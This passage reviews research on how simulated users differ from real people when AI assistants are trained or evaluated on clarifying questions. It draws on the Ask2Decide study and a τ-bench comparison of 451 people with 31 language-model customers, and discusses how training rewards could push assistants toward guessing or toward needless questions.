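Training with the role-played user could teach an assistant to guess first, because that user states the missing fact after 93% of failed guesses, while people do so after 57%. Suppose a guess works 20% of the time. If it fails and the user states the missing fact, the second plan works. If the user just says "that's wrong", the second plan is another guess. Guessing then leads to a working plan within two attempts about 96% of the time with the role-played user (0.2 + 0.8 × (0.93 + 0.07 × 0.2)) and about 72% of the time with people (0.2 + 0.8 × (0.57 + 0.43 × 0.2)). If asking first leads to a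 working plan 85% of the time, training with the role-played user would favour guessing, although asking would be better with people.

Ask2Decide is an evaluation, so Tang and colleagues didn't train an agent with a simulated user, but they found that feedback can partly make up for not asking questions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked only 0.6 questions per task, and almost none of its first plans could be carried out. After rejections, its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62, where 0 is the best possible plan and 1 is an unusable one. Tang and colleagues recommend scoring the first plan separately. A training reward that counts only the final plan wouldn't distinguish an agent that asked from one that was corrected.

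The effect on an agent that hasn't trained with the simulated user is smaller than one might expect from the 43% and 7%. With people, 7.6% of the final plans were unusable, compared with 6.1% with the role-played user. The first plans were worse with the role-played user (48.5% unusable, against 32.9%), so that user wasn't easier in every way. Training could make the difference between people and the role-played user matter more, because it rewards an agent for finding whatever its user does reliably.

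Tang and colleagues also built a more realistic simulated user. A program draws its behaviour from rates measured in the human sessions, such as how often to reject a plan without explaining, and a language model then chooses the facts and writes the reply. When replying to a wrong plan, this simulated user left out the fact needed to correct it 48% of the time. Averaged over eleven measures, it differed from people about half as much as the ordinary role-played user did.

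The human figures come from only 19 people with no stake in the plans. The app showed them the hidden facts and could tell them whether a plan was wrong. A real user who needed the driver back by 10:00 might explain more readily, or might not notice the problem until the driver was late.

### Customers who are too easy to help

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made a larger comparison in customer service. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the same airline and retail customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-Bench. The agent, which was GPT-5.2 with every customer, succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulated customers, reaching 77.8%.

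Several differences could affect what an assistant learns about asking:

- **Simulated customers tend to give more information at once.** They may open with a full name, an email address and an order number, where a person might say only that they need help with a return. An assistant trained with them has less reason to ask, and little practice at finding out what a short request means.
- **They rarely send short messages.** Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. An assistant could learn to ask broad questions and expect full answers. The people in Ask2Decide were brief as well, with a median reply of 15 characters.
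- **Some hedge too much, and others too little.** GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, even when its instructions were clear. Practising with it could teach an assistant to confirm wishes that are already settled. UserLM-8b hedged in only 3.0% of its messages, which could teach an assistant to take every answer at face value.
- **They stay polite.** GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, and people were more likely to blame the agent. A customer who never gets annoyed gives the assistant no reason to avoid a needless question, unless the reward includes a penalty for it.
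- **They find their own way around problems.** GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, for example by offering an email address instead, compared with 8.4% for people. The assistant then gets less practice at rephrasing a question that has failed.

These lessons are hypothetical, since Zhou and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the conversations. They also counted most of these behaviours by matching words and patterns, which is approximate. Their participants played customers from written instructions, so real customers with their own problems may differ from both groups.

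Simulated users also give higher ratings than people do. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent's overall performance were higher by 18% of the rating scale. This is a concern for training methods such as Sun and colleagues' effort penalties, which depend on the simulated user's judgment of how burdensome a question is. If it rates questions as less burdensome than people do, the assistant will learn to ask too many.

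Fine-tuned users didn't come closer to people than general-purpose models did in this comparison. On an index that combines behaviour, task results and ratings, the best general-purpose model scored 76.0 out of 100 and UserLM-8b scored 62.0, while people agreed with each other at 92.7. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues think specialised models like this one struggle to follow complex instructions. Suh and colleagues expected the same difficulty with their own fine-tuned user, which had learned from open-ended chats with a one-line goal. This matters for clarifying questions because a simulated user has to remember a list of hidden details and reveal only the ones the assistant asks about.

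Describing human behaviour in the prompt didn't solve the problem either. In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings about people. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users widened.
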